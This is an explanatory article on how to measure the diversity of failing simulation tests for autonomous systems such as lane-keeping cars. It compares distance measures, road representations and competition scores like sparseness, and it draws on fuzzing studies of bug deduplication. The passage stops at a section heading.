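# Measuring the diversity of failing test cases for autonomous systems

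## Failing tests, faults and why a count of failures misleads

Engineers do much of their testing of self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous systems in simulation. A program generates situations, a simulator runs the system through each one, and a monitor records the runs that violate a safety requirement. A long test campaign can return hundreds of violations, but many may be near-copies caused by a single defect, so the total is a poor guide to how much the campaign has found. Researchers therefore also try to measure how different the violations are from one another.

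### A car that must stay in its lane

The usual test problem is lane keeping, in which a simulated car must stay in its lane on a computer-generated road. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attributes the popularity of lane keeping to its importance for safety and its suitability for controlled experiments. Panichella, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *SBST Tool Competition 2021*, describe a set-up that later studies adopted. Each road is defined by a sequence of points on a flat map 200 metres square. Software joins the points with a smooth curve and uses it as the centre line of a two-lane road, surrounded by plain grass in sunny weather. The car must drive from the first point to the last. The software rejects roads that cross themselves, run off the map or bend too sharply to drive without entering the other lane, and these roads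 do not count as failures.

The system under test is the driving software. In the 2021 competition, this was BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in driver. It receives the shape of the whole road in advance and plans a path that keeps the car near the speed limit and inside the lane. Because it doesn't use camera images, its failures are failures of planning and control.

The requirement limits how much of the car may be outside its lane. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, write it as □(BOLP ≤ b), where □ means "at all times", BOLP is the share of the car's body outside the lane at a given moment, and b is the limit. They set b to 0.95, so a run failed only if more than 95% of the car's body was outside the lane at some point. A road on which that happens is a failing test, which other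 authors call a counterexample or a falsifying input.

A pass or fail result gives a search little guidance, so testers also compute how close each run came to the limit. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard measure, robustness. It is large when a run stays far from a violation, small and positive when the run comes close, and negative when the run breaks the requirement. For the lane requirement, it equals b minus the largest BOLP in the run. Peltomäki and colleagues show two six-point roads that look much alike. The largest BOLP was 0.26 on one road, which gives a robustness of 0.95 − 0.26 = 0.69, and 0.99 on the other, which gives −0.04. They judged that a person would have driven both equally well.

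A test generator is the program that proposes the roads. It may draw them at random, breed new ones from old ones that scored well, or train a neural network to produce them. Any method can test only a limited number of roads, because a simulator needs time to drive each one and gets through a few hundred in two hours. Faster computers have not removed this limit. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) still treats simulation as the main bottleneck in testing drones, and uses a small neural network to screen obstacle layouts before simulating any. On average, 42% of the layouts then simulated brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% for the constrained random generator that had supplied the training data.

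### Failures and faults

A failure is a single event, such as the car leaving its lane on a particular road in a particular run. A fault is the defect that causes it. For example, if the car's speed planner brakes too late for a tight bend after a long straight, that one fault can produce a failure on every road that contains such a bend.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives a practical way to decide whether two failures in ordinary software share a fault. Two inputs that crash a program expose the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. In principle, the same rule applies to the car. If correcting the braking point prevents the failures on both roads, one fault caused both. But the rule requires a repair, and testers usually count failures before anyone has made one.

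Faults are even harder to define in neural networks, which have no faulty line of code to correct. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) call the notion of a fault in these networks "elusive". They group similar misclassified images and assume that each group corresponds to one fault. Much work on autonomous systems makes a similar assumption, so the number of "faults" a paper reports may depend on it.

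Some failures involve no fault in the system under test, such as a crash that happens because another car cuts in too late for any driver to brake in time. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), a study of highway driving, discards such crashes by checking whether the other vehicle kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre.

Published metrics often treat failing tests and faults as the same thing. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) rates tools for choosing self-driving tests partly by simulation time per fault, where the denominator is "the number of faults, i.e., the number of failing test cases". *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) scores tools by the "average percentage of faults detected", which measures how early the faults appear in an ordered list. The formula uses only the positions of the failing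 tests, so a tool would get the same score whether those tests exposed one defect or many.

### The failure region

The failing tests that a campaign finds are a sample of the failure region, which *VPP-ART* (2021) defines as the set of all inputs that cause a failure, tested or not. The failure rate is the share of all possible inputs that lie in this region. According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), both the rate and the layout of the region are fixed but unknown before testing starts.

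For the car, Peltomäki and colleagues encode a road as five curvature values, each between −0.07 and 0.07, and compute the road's points from them. Every road is a point in a five-dimensional box, and the failure region is part of that box. Of the valid roads that their random generator simulated, about 2.6% failed, which gives a rough idea of how small the failure region is.

Studies of ordinary programs have repeatedly found that failing inputs cluster together. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) distinguishes compact blocks, long thin strips and scattered points, and reports the view that blocks and strips are more common than points. A block pattern may be one compact area or several separate ones. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) says that autonomous systems that act over time can also fail in several distinct ways, and that ordinary falsification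 methods tend to converge on one of them.

The separate pieces do not always correspond one-to-one with faults. A car that brakes too late may run wide on both left-hand and right-hand bends. Mirroring a road flips the sign of all its curvature values and moves it to the opposite side of the box, so a single fault can produce two pieces that lie far apart. Two faults can also overlap, when either one alone would push the car wide on the same bend.

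### Why failures repeat

Once a generator has found a failing road, the easiest way to find more is to try similar ones. If it shifts one curvature value slightly and simulates the result, the car meets almost the same bend at almost the same speed, and is more likely to leave the lane than on a new random road. If the car does leave the lane, the count of failures rises to two. The generator can then change another value or combine the two failing roads. Not every similar road fails, because the region of failing roads has edges, but a search that keeps the roads that scored well will drift towards the middle of that region and stay there.

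Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021), in *GABezier at the SBST 2021 Tool Competition*, show this effect with two versions of one road generator. The generator is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of roads and breeds new ones from those where the car went furthest off course. After each failure, the exploiting version carried on until its time ran out, while the exploring version discarded its population and started again from random roads. In five-hour runs, the exploiting version found an average of 45.4 failing roads and the exploring version found 3. But the exploring version's failures were more diverse, scoring 19.9 against 9.07 on the competition's diversity measure, which compares the stretches of road around each failure.

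The evidence is thin, though. Only three of the five exploring runs found the two or more failures that the measure needs, and they found two, three and eight. In a second set of ten runs, with two hours each, a speed limit and a stricter lane limit, the exploiting version found more failures (35.7 against 0.9) and scored higher (12.79 against 10.25). The 10.25 comes from only two exploring runs, which scored 2.4 and 18.1. Restarting greatly reduces the number of failures found, but it is harder to tell from these runs how much variety it adds.

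Tests of other systems also produce repeated failures. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) warns that two failing scenes may differ only by a small turn of a piece of luggage. Shrinah and colleagues' drone-test generator first keeps the layouts with the smallest predicted clearance. Since these may vary little, a later stage swaps some of them for layouts that differ more. In the highway study, Humeniuk and colleagues removed near-duplicates and still had roughly 200 "unique" failures for each of two driving controllers. When they grouped these by the sequence of events before the crash, such as a cut-in followed by braking, they found about 12 patterns per controller. They did not repair the controllers to check whether each pattern came from a separate fault.

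### What fuzzing found when it counted bugs

Researchers in fuzzing, a neighbouring field, have checked failure counts against actual repairs. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers produce so many crashes that they need deduplication, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) defines as removing every test case that triggers the same bug as another. A fuzzer cannot tell directly which bug caused a crash, so it uses a proxy. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, treats a crash as unique if the run took a branch that no earlier crash took, or missed one that all earlier crashes shared.

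Klees and colleagues tested this rule on cxxfilt, a small utility for programmers. They ran AFL and a faster descendant, AFLFast, in 24-hour runs and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique under the rule. They then built 812 later versions of cxxfilt, which contained years of bug fixes, and ran every input on each one. They identified the fix for each input by finding the version in which it stopped causing a crash, and checked by hand that each fix dealt with one bug. All but about a hundred of the inputs traced back to nine fixes.

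The inputs were also spread very unevenly across the bugs, with one bug accounting for 31,103 of them and another for two. Every run found the same three common bugs, and no run found all nine. Counting "unique" crashes would have greatly overstated AFLFast's improvement over AFL. AFLFast produced many more of these crashes (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but it found only slightly more bugs, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

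Stack hashing, a finer rule, helped only in part. It groups crashes by the last few function calls before the program stopped, and it reduced the same inputs to 595 groups, still 66 for every bug. It also made the opposite error, mixing crashes from different bugs in about 16% of the groups. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a bug was grouped with crashes from another bug, so deduplication would have discarded it. These results come from one program, and the study does not establish how far its proportions hold for others. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, still finds "unique crashes" unreliable, because one bug can crash a program along many different paths.

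Unlike Klees and colleagues, testers of lane-keeping software seldom have a history of hundreds of repaired versions on which to rerun the failing test roads. Retraining a neural network may also fix some failures and cause others. These problems are a large part of why the field measures differences between the tests themselves.

### Diversity among the failing tests

Testers want different failures partly because they help with diagnosis. If a car fails on twenty copies of one bend, an engineer cannot tell whether the tightness of the bend matters or the straight before it. Failures on varied roads can separate the two. Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, expect this to save developers time. Varied failures may also come from several faults, which gives the engineer more to repair before the next round of testing. Even before any repair,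 they indicate the conditions in which the car is dangerous. These benefits are plausible, but Peltomäki and colleagues called the benefit for diagnosis a hypothesis in 2022, and experiments are needed to establish whether diverse tests reveal more faults.

A diversity score is a single number that should rise as the tests in a set differ more. A generator could spread 300 roads evenly over the whole input space and find eight failures, all on the same kind of left-hand bend. The full set would then be diverse even though the failures were alike. Peltomäki and Porres therefore separate input diversity, which compares the tests regardless of what the system did, from input diversity among falsifying tests alone. Birchler and colleagues computed their curvature-based score over every road that a tool had selected. On average, between 38% and 80% of those roads failed, depending on the tool,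 so the score does not measure the diversity of the failures alone.

The 2022 experiment by Peltomäki and colleagues measured the failing roads only, and it shows how far a count and a diversity score can diverge. They compared three generators on the lane-keeping task, with two hours per run and 20 runs each. The first drew roads at random. The second, Frenetic, was a genetic algorithm that had been among the best in the 2021 competition. The third was their own WOGAN, which learns as it goes:

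1. It simulates 60 random roads.
2. It trains one neural network to predict, from a road's shape, how far the car will leave its lane.
3. It trains a second network to produce roads that resemble the worst ones so far. Early in a run it also learns from milder roads, and later almost only from the worst.
4. It draws candidates from the second network until the first rates one as promising enough, simulates that road, adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

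To measure the diversity of a run's failing roads, the researchers reduced each road to 75 evenly spaced points, rotated it to start straight up, and recorded the angles along it as a list of 74 numbers. They then calculated the Euclidean distance between the lists for every pair of failing roads and used the median as the run's diversity. The table gives averages over the 20 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

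| Generator | Roads simulated | Failing roads | Diversity of failing roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 337.7 (2.28) | 8.70 (3.81) | 16.41 (4.66) |
| WOGAN | 253.8 (14.54) | 31.30 (11.61) | 11.51 (4.59) |
| Frenetic | 201.25 (11.56) | 21.50 (6.74) | 16.85 (2.05) |

WOGAN found the most failures and random search by far the fewest. WOGAN's failures were also the least diverse, while random search's were about as diverse as Frenetic's. Compared with Frenetic, WOGAN found significantly more failures (p = 0.02) with significantly less diversity (p = 0.0001). The paper attributes this to a conflict between the two goals, since a generator can raise its count by exploiting failures it has already found. It accepts that the data suggest WOGAN "removes diversity", but maintains that WOGAN's failures are still reasonably varied and that the trade-off needs closer study. WOGAN's lower median diversity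 does not prove that it missed any kind of failure that random search found, because it might have found them all along with many near-copies, which would also lower the median.

The comparison of WOGAN with random search is fair because both built their roads from six points. Frenetic's roads started from about twenty and, according to the paper, are more varied by nature. Reducing every road to 75 points makes the lists equally long, but a curve through twenty points can still wind more than a curve through six. Frenetic also mirrors failing roads, reverses them, or cuts them in half and swaps the halves. By the paper's account, the results count as diverse by construction under many similarity measures. Some of Frenetic's 16.85 may therefore reflect how it draws roads and how the score compares them, rather than variety in the ways the car went wrong.

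## How to decide whether two failing tests are similar

Every diversity score depends on how testers compare individual tests, such as two roads on which a driving system failed. They must choose what to compare, how to represent it as numbers or symbols, and which distance to compute. Two scores that differ in any of these choices can rank the same sets of failures differently. Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, note that published studies had reported their choice of diversity measure but, as far as they knew, never justified it.

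### What to compare

Testers can compare the inputs, the system's behaviour, or features extracted from either. For the lane-keeping car, the input is the road, and the behaviour includes the car's speed, steering and position over time. A feature summarises one of these as a single number, such as the sharpness of the tightest bend or the largest steering angle.

Comparing inputs takes the least computation, because a tester can calculate the distance between two roads before simulating either. Comparing behaviour requires running both tests first. Features are easy to interpret, but they discard information. For example, two roads with the same tightest bend may have little else in common.

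Tests with traffic and weather can be compared in still more ways. *DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) compares its tool with an earlier one on the diversity of the environment settings they introduce and, separately, on the diversity of the scenarios they generate.

### Representation and scale

The same road can be represented as a list of map points, curvature values or turning angles, and the choice affects which differences count most. Take a straight road in the format that Peltomäki and colleagues use, with a fixed starting point and five steps of 15 metres. Changing the first curvature value from 0 to 0.02 turns the road by about 17 degrees and moves all five points after the start, by a total of about 56 metres. Making the same change to the last value moves only the last point, by about 2.2 metres. A distance based on map points therefore gives the early bend about 25 times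 the weight of the late one, while a distance based on curvature values weights them equally because each bend changes one value by 0.02.

Scale matters whenever a test combines quantities with different ranges. Peltomäki and Porres test a simulated automatic transmission with throttle values from 0 to 100 and brake values from 0 to 325. They convert each value x in a range from A to B to a number between −1 and 1:

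x′ = (2x − A − B) / (B − A)

Suppose two tests differ by 60 on both the throttle and the brake. After scaling, the differences are 1.2 for the throttle and about 0.37 for the brake, because 60 is a much larger part of the throttle's range. Without scaling, quantities with wide ranges dominate the distance. In the same authors' test of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, the range of starting yaw angles is five times as wide as the range of pitch angles.

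Scaling assumes that changing the brake across its full range matters as much as changing the throttle across its full range, but the system may not respond equally to both.

### Five common distances

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, extended to any number of coordinates:

d(x, y) = √ Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

For x = (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) and y = (0.5, 0.1, −0.1), the differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

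The largest difference in any coordinate ignores all the others:

d(x, y) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Euclidean distance and the largest difference in any one coordinate can give different results for which tests are close. A test that differs from another by 0.4 in one coordinate out of four has a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from it, and so does a test that differs by 0.2 in all four. The largest difference is 0.4 for the first test and 0.2 for the second.

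Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, applies to sequences of symbols. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. A computer finds it by filling in a table, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i symbols of one sequence and the first j symbols of the other:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

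Here c is 0 if the two latest symbols match and 1 if they do not, and the table starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. If S is a straight piece of road, L a left bend and R a right bend, the roads SSLSR and SLSR have an edit distance of 1, because deleting one S from the longer road gives the shorter one. Comparing them position by position would find three mismatches in the first four places, although the roads differ only in the length of the opening straight. Klikovits and colleagues describe a version for roads that uses the angles between successive segments. Since angles vary continuously, testers who use plain edit distance must also decide how close two angles have to be to count as the same symbol.

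Jaccard distance compares sets. It is 1 minus the number of shared elements divided by the number of elements in either set:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one road contains a short straight, a long straight, a gentle left and a sharp right, and another contains a short straight, a gentle left and a sharp left, they share two of five kinds of segment. Their distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Order and repetition make no difference to a set, so a sharp bend after a long straight counts the same as a sharp bend before it. But the order may determine whether a car that brakes too late leaves the lane.

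Fréchet distance compares whole curves. Imagine two vehicles that each drive along one of the roads, never reversing but free to vary their speed, and note the widest gap between them on the way. The Fréchet distance is the smallest that this widest gap can be:

F(P, Q) = min over all speed schedules of maxₜ ‖P(t) − Q(t)‖

Suppose one road runs through (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and another runs through (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 1), with one vehicle on each. If the vehicles move in step, the gaps between them at these points are 1, 3 and 1. No other schedule can bring the widest gap below 3, because (2, 3) is 3 away from the nearest point on the first road. The distance between the roads is therefore 3. A single detour can determine this distance, even if the roads are close everywhere else.

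### Images and text

These distances work poorly on raw images and sentences. Moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel, and two sentences can describe the same scene in different words. Testers can instead use an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a trained neural network computes from an image or text. The network's training tends to give similar content similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

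d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For the embeddings u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product u · v is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

Some networks place images and text in the same space. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, describes a tool that paints pedestrians into street scenes and uses one such network, CLIP, to discard pictures that do not match the written request.

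An embedding reflects whatever the network learned to distinguish, which may not be what matters for driving. Song and colleagues also describe tests that add fog to clear street scenes, on the assumption that the car should steer the same way. An embedding may place the clear and foggy versions far apart. It may also place "a van cuts in from the left" very close to "a van cuts in from the right", although the two could lead to different crashes.

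### Similarity functions in one test generator

Peltomäki and Porres use two similarity measures in their 2024 evaluation of WOGAN, one for input signals and one for roads. Both are meant to range from 0 for maximally different tests to 1 for identical ones, but the printed formulas do not quite do this.

A signal in their tests holds a constant value for a few seconds, then jumps to the next, so a short list of scaled values describes it fully. The printed similarity is

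f(x, y) = 1 − 2 maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Because the scaled values lie between −1 and 1, two of them can differ by as much as 2, and f can fall to −3. The formula also conflicts with the paper's explanation that a similarity of at least 0.95 means no piece of the signal differs by more than 5%. At a similarity of 0.95, the printed formula allows a difference of only 0.025, or 1.25% of the range. The formula 1 − ½ maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ| fits both the stated range and the 5%, so the printed 2 should probably be ½.

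The error in the printed formula could change which tests count as similar. If two throttle signals agree except in one piece, where one is 40 and the other is 50, the scaled difference is 0.2. The corrected formula gives a similarity of 0.9, which just meets the threshold used in the paper's experiments, while the printed formula gives 0.6. Anyone reproducing the diversity figures would need to check which version the code uses.

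For roads, the paper adds up the distances between corresponding control points, the points that the simulator joins into a road. With d curvature values there are d + 1 points, and the similarity is

f(t₁, t₂) = 1 − Σᵢ ‖pᵢ(t₁) − pᵢ(t₂)‖ / (K_d (d + 1))

The constant K_d is supposed to keep the similarity between 0 and 1. For five curvature values, the paper sets it to 39.79/(d + 1). The two factors of d + 1 then cancel, which leaves a total distance divided by 39.79. If the points are in metres, this divisor is too small. A straight road and a steady bend with a radius of 100 metres, both well within the permitted curvature, have control points about 61 metres apart in total, which gives a similarity of −0.54. If 39.79 was meant as an average distance per point, so that K₅ is 39.79, the similarity becomes 0.74.

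Even with the constants corrected, the two measures combine differences in different ways. One large difference makes two signals dissimilar, even if their other pieces agree closely. The similarity of two roads depends on their total displacement, so many small displacements can have the same effect as one large one.

### A road, a rotated copy and a bent copy

Klikovits and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of six roads. Roads A to D have clearly different bends. Road E is D turned slightly on the map, and F resembles D but bends a little more smoothly. The researchers argue that adding E to a test set should not change a measure based purely on curvature, since the car meets the same bends, but that adding F should, because it makes the car drive one long, continuous turn. But the average curvature of F is close to that of D and E, so a comparison of averages could miss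 this difference.

A smaller example makes it possible to calculate the distances. Each of these roads starts at (0, 0) and has three straight segments of 50 metres:

- The original goes straight up the map for two segments, then turns 40 degrees to the right. Its later points are (0, 50), (0, 100) and (32.1, 138.3).
- The rotated copy is the same road turned 30 degrees clockwise about its start. Its later points are (25, 43.3), (50, 86.6) and (97.0, 103.7).
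- The bent copy starts like the original but turns 10 degrees to the right after the first segment, then 40 degrees after the second. Its later points are (0, 50), (8.7, 99.2) and (47.0, 131.4).

The original and the rotated copy have the same list of turning angles, (0, 40), and the bent copy has (10, 40). Each turning angle counts as one symbol in the edit and Jaccard distances.

| Distance | Original and rotated | Original and bent | Rotated and bent |
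|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, map points (m) | 93.5 | 18.6 | 76.2 |
| Largest coordinate difference, map points (m) | 64.8 | 14.8 | 50.0 |
| Fréchet, map points (m) | 73.5 | 16.4 | 57.2 |
| Euclidean, turning angles (degrees) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Edit distance, turning angles | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard, turning angles | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Under all three distances, the original road and its rotated copy are the least similar pair when roads are represented as map points, but identical when they are represented as turning angles. In this example, the representation matters more than the distance formula. A tester who used map points to pick two varied roads would choose two that differ only in the direction they face.

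Turning angles are the better choice for software that plans a path from the shape of the road. Klikovits and colleagues point out that such planners depend on how sharp the turns are, not on whether the road heads north or east. Direction might matter for software that steers by camera, because driving towards a low sun is harder than driving away from it.

The 2022 comparison of WOGAN, Frenetic and random search removed differences in rotation by turning every road to start straight up. This would make the original and the rotated copy coincide, but it does not remove differences due to mirroring. The original's mirror image has turning angles of (0, −40), so its Euclidean distance from the original is 80 degrees, eight times that of the bent copy. If one fault makes the car fail on both roads, the score will count them as very different failures. Testers could avoid this by measuring the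 distance from one road to another and to the other's mirror image, then using the smaller value, but they would then miss a fault that affects only left-hand bends.

### Inputs and behaviour

Even a well-chosen measure of distance between roads can be a poor predictor of how the car behaves on them. Peltomäki and colleagues show two look-alike roads where at most 26% of the car left its lane on one and 99% on the other. A small change in the input can push the car past a limit, for instance by turning a bend that it can just take into one that it cannot. Roads that are far apart on the map, such as the rotated road and its original, may also produce the same behaviour.

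Testers distinguish input diversity from behavioural diversity, which Peltomäki and Porres describe as taking account of the system's states or outputs. Testers can achieve behavioural diversity by specifying it in advance. *Testing cyber-physical systems with explicit output coverage* lists requirements on the system's outputs and searches for inputs that together satisfy all of them. Testers can also record what the system does and measure the distance between the recordings.

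Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, take the second approach with Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their tool changes the routes and speeds of other vehicles in a simulator and looks for runs in which Apollo's car collides, crosses a forbidden line or fails to reach its destination. It compares behaviour as follows:

1. It records the motion of Apollo's car, including its speed and heading, and interpolates the recording so that there is one entry every 0.1 seconds.
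2. It slides a window of ten entries along the recording and summarises each second of driving with eight statistics per quantity, such as the mean, the variance and the average change.
3. It sorts these summaries into ten groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. Each group stands for a kind of driving, and the run becomes a sequence of group labels.
4. It counts the positions at which two sequences differ, adds the difference in their lengths and divides by the longer length.

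For example, the sequences AABC and ABBCCC differ at one of their first four positions and by two in length, so their distance is (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5.

The researchers rejected dynamic time warping, a common method that stretches or compresses sequences in time to align them. This method would give a distance of zero between a normal drive and one in which the car crawls behind a slow vehicle, because both drives go through the same kinds of driving in the same order. Fréchet distance similarly allows any speed along either curve, which suits comparing road shapes but can hide differences in how a car drove.

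The tool keeps a non-failing test as a starting point for new ones if its behaviour is more than 0.4 away from everything already stored, or if it came closer to a violation than the test it was derived from. The distance therefore guides the search but does not score the failures found. The researchers inspected the failures and sorted them by the car's behaviour and the apparent cause, which gave 16 patterns, including a failure to predict the movement of a partly hidden vehicle.

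Each version of the tool ran five times, for 12 hours, on each of four driving tasks. On average, the full version found about 63 violations and 7.2 patterns per run. Without the behavioural distance, the tool searched only for violations and found more of them (about 70), but only 4.5 patterns. Random testing found fewer than half as many violations (about 32) but slightly more patterns (5.1).

This is good evidence that behavioural guidance can diversify a search, though people judged what counted as a pattern and nobody checked those judgements by repairing Apollo. The patterns also depend partly on behaviour, which the guidance was designed to vary. Window length mattered too, with windows of 1, 5, 10 and 15 entries leading to totals of 5, 7, 10 and 8 patterns on one task. A window of one entry records the car's state at an instant, so it cannot show whether the car is accelerating into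 a turn or slowing down.

Behavioural distances of this kind have the drawback that every test must be simulated, and also that the groups depend on the runs used to form them. Cheng and colleagues' tool refits its groups whenever it finds new behaviour, so the distance between the same two runs can change during a campaign. To compare two campaigns fairly, a tester would need to fit one set of groups and apply it to both.

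Many test generators vary the inputs and assume that the behaviour will vary too. Klikovits and colleagues found no earlier study that checked this assumption for roads, and planned to check it using more than 97,000 simulated roads.

### Many measures, few comparisons

For roads alone, Klikovits and colleagues describe nine families of distance. Besides those already defined, these include the area between two curves and the sum of absolute differences between road features such as smoothness. They combined these distances with various ways of turning them into a single score and added a few measures that need no pairwise distances, which gave them 47 diversity measures to study. Peltomäki and Porres changed their measure between papers, comparing lists of 74 angles in 2022 and control points in 2024, so the diversity figures in the two papers are on different scales.

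Generative AI has widened the range of things to compare. The 91 studies that Song and colleagues reviewed use dozens of datasets and more than a dozen simulators to produce street images, vehicle trajectories, simulator scripts and reconstructions of real crashes. Most compare their methods with earlier ones on qualities such as realism, diversity and criticality (how dangerous a scenario is). Some use distances between scenarios, and others compare statistical distributions. A pixel or embedding distance between street images has no direct counterpart for a list of vehicle positions. Nearly every study reports an improvement over its chosen baselines, but two studies that report greater diversity may have measured different properties of different objects.

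To compare two generators, a researcher must therefore collect the failing tests from both and apply the same measure to all of them. It is worth repeating the comparison with a second representation, such as turning angles if the first used map points. If the ranking of the generators reverses, as the ranking of the road pairs does in the table, the result depends on the representation, and the researcher has to decide which differences matter for the system under test.

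## Scores that average distances, and how they mislead

A distance compares two failing tests, but a campaign may return dozens. To score the whole set, testers often average the distances between all pairs. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, describe the same practice in evaluations of image generators, recommender systems and programs that design molecules. Song and colleagues list a version of it among the scores used for generated driving scenarios. This average is simple to compute, but it can rank a set containing duplicates above a set of tests that all differ.

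### Four scores from the same distances

Suppose a campaign has found n failing tests, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between tests i and j. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average pairwise distance is

A = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

The median pairwise distance is the middle value when the same distances are sorted. Two other scores first pick out one distance for each test and then average over the tests. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the most similar other test:

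N = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

The farthest-neighbour score uses the distance to the least similar one:

F = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ dᵢⱼ

Suppose there are three failing roads, A, B and C. The distance is 2 between A and B, 9 between B and C, and 10 between A and C. These distances have an average of 7 and a median of 9. The distances from A, B and C to their nearest neighbours are 2, 2 and 9, which average 4.33. The distances to their farthest neighbours are 10, 9 and 10, which average 9.67.

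With two failing tests, all four scores equal the distance between the tests. With a single failing test there are no distances, so none of the scores has a value.

### Sparseness in the self-driving competitions

The 2021 competition for lane-keeping test generators used the farthest-neighbour score under the name "sparseness". Panichella and colleagues calculated it in two steps:

1. For each failure, they cut out 60 metres of road around the place where the car left its lane. The 30 metres before that place reflect the car's recent acceleration and steering, and the 30 metres after it reflect the path the car had planned.
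2. They measured a weighted edit distance between every two of these segments, took each segment's largest distance to any other, and averaged the results.

Comparing only the segment stops irrelevant parts of a road from making two failures look different. But a car at 70 km/h covers 30 metres in about a second and a half, so if it runs wide because it reached a bend too fast after a long straight, the segment may include the bend but leave out most of the straight.

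Using the largest distance causes a worse problem. Suppose nine failures are identical and a tenth lies at distance 1 from them, the largest distance possible. Every failure's farthest neighbour is then at distance 1, so the sparseness is 1, the highest possible score, and ninety more copies would not change it. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a similar example in a unit square, where eight copies at each of two opposite corners reach the maximum. Panichella and colleagues wanted diverse failures because repeated ones waste computing time, but sparseness hardly penalises repetition.

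Sparseness also tends to rise with the number of failures, because each failure is more likely to have another far from it. If tests fall at random on a line of length 1, the expected sparseness is 0.33 for two tests, 0.65 for ten and 0.74 for a hundred. The expected average pairwise distance is 0.33 in all three cases.

This should have helped the tools that found many failures, but one that found very few still scored well. Swat, which builds roads from random sequences of straights and turns, found fewer than three failures per five-hour run on average. Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, compared the competition's published results with those of four generators of their own. According to their rank tests, every Swat run with a sparseness value scored higher than every such run by their four generators and by GABExploit, the exploiting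 version of Klück and colleagues' genetic algorithm. Swat's failures may well have been more varied, but a score from two or three failures rests on at most three distances, and one more failure could change it greatly.

Many runs found too few failures to compute a sparseness value. This affected GABExplore, the exploring version of the same genetic algorithm, as well as 40% of the five-hour runs of the original version of Deeper, Moghadam and colleagues' tool, and about 70% of Swat's two-hour runs. Moghadam and colleagues left a tool out of their diversity tests if more than 20% of its runs lacked a value. This is reasonable for a statistical test, but it excludes the tools that found the fewest failures.

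Testers who keep such tools must decide how to treat missing values. Counting GABExplore's eight two-hour runs without a value as 0 would have lowered its average from 10.25 to 2.05. Leaving such runs out rewards a generator for its rare successes, but counting them as 0 mixes how often a generator finds failures with how different those failures are. Peltomäki and Porres score an empty set as 0 in their own measure, which counts clusters.

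After one year, the organisers replaced sparseness with a ten-by-ten feature map, described in *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022). The map is a grid that places each failure by how many directions the road segment covers and how much the car's steering varies. A tool's diversity was the share of the occupied cells that it reached. The slides for the first contest, *Search-Based Software Testing Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), had already proposed such maps to make failures easier to interpret.

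Gambi and colleagues wrote that simple distances between inputs are "inadequate to capture driving agents' behavior". Their objection is to comparing roads, and measuring the distance between recordings of the car's behaviour could have answered it. They did not mention the problem with copies, but the map reduces it too, because a second failure in the same cell adds nothing. In the tests of the simulator's built-in driver, WOGAN averaged 330.3 failures and the next-best tool, AmbieGen, averaged 90.4. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) acknowledged in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* that AmbieGen nevertheless had the higher diversity.

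Later contests have continued to measure diversity by counting. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) extended the map to four features. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), which covers tests of an in-car assistant, scores each tool by the share of failure clusters it reaches.

### How the average rewards extremes

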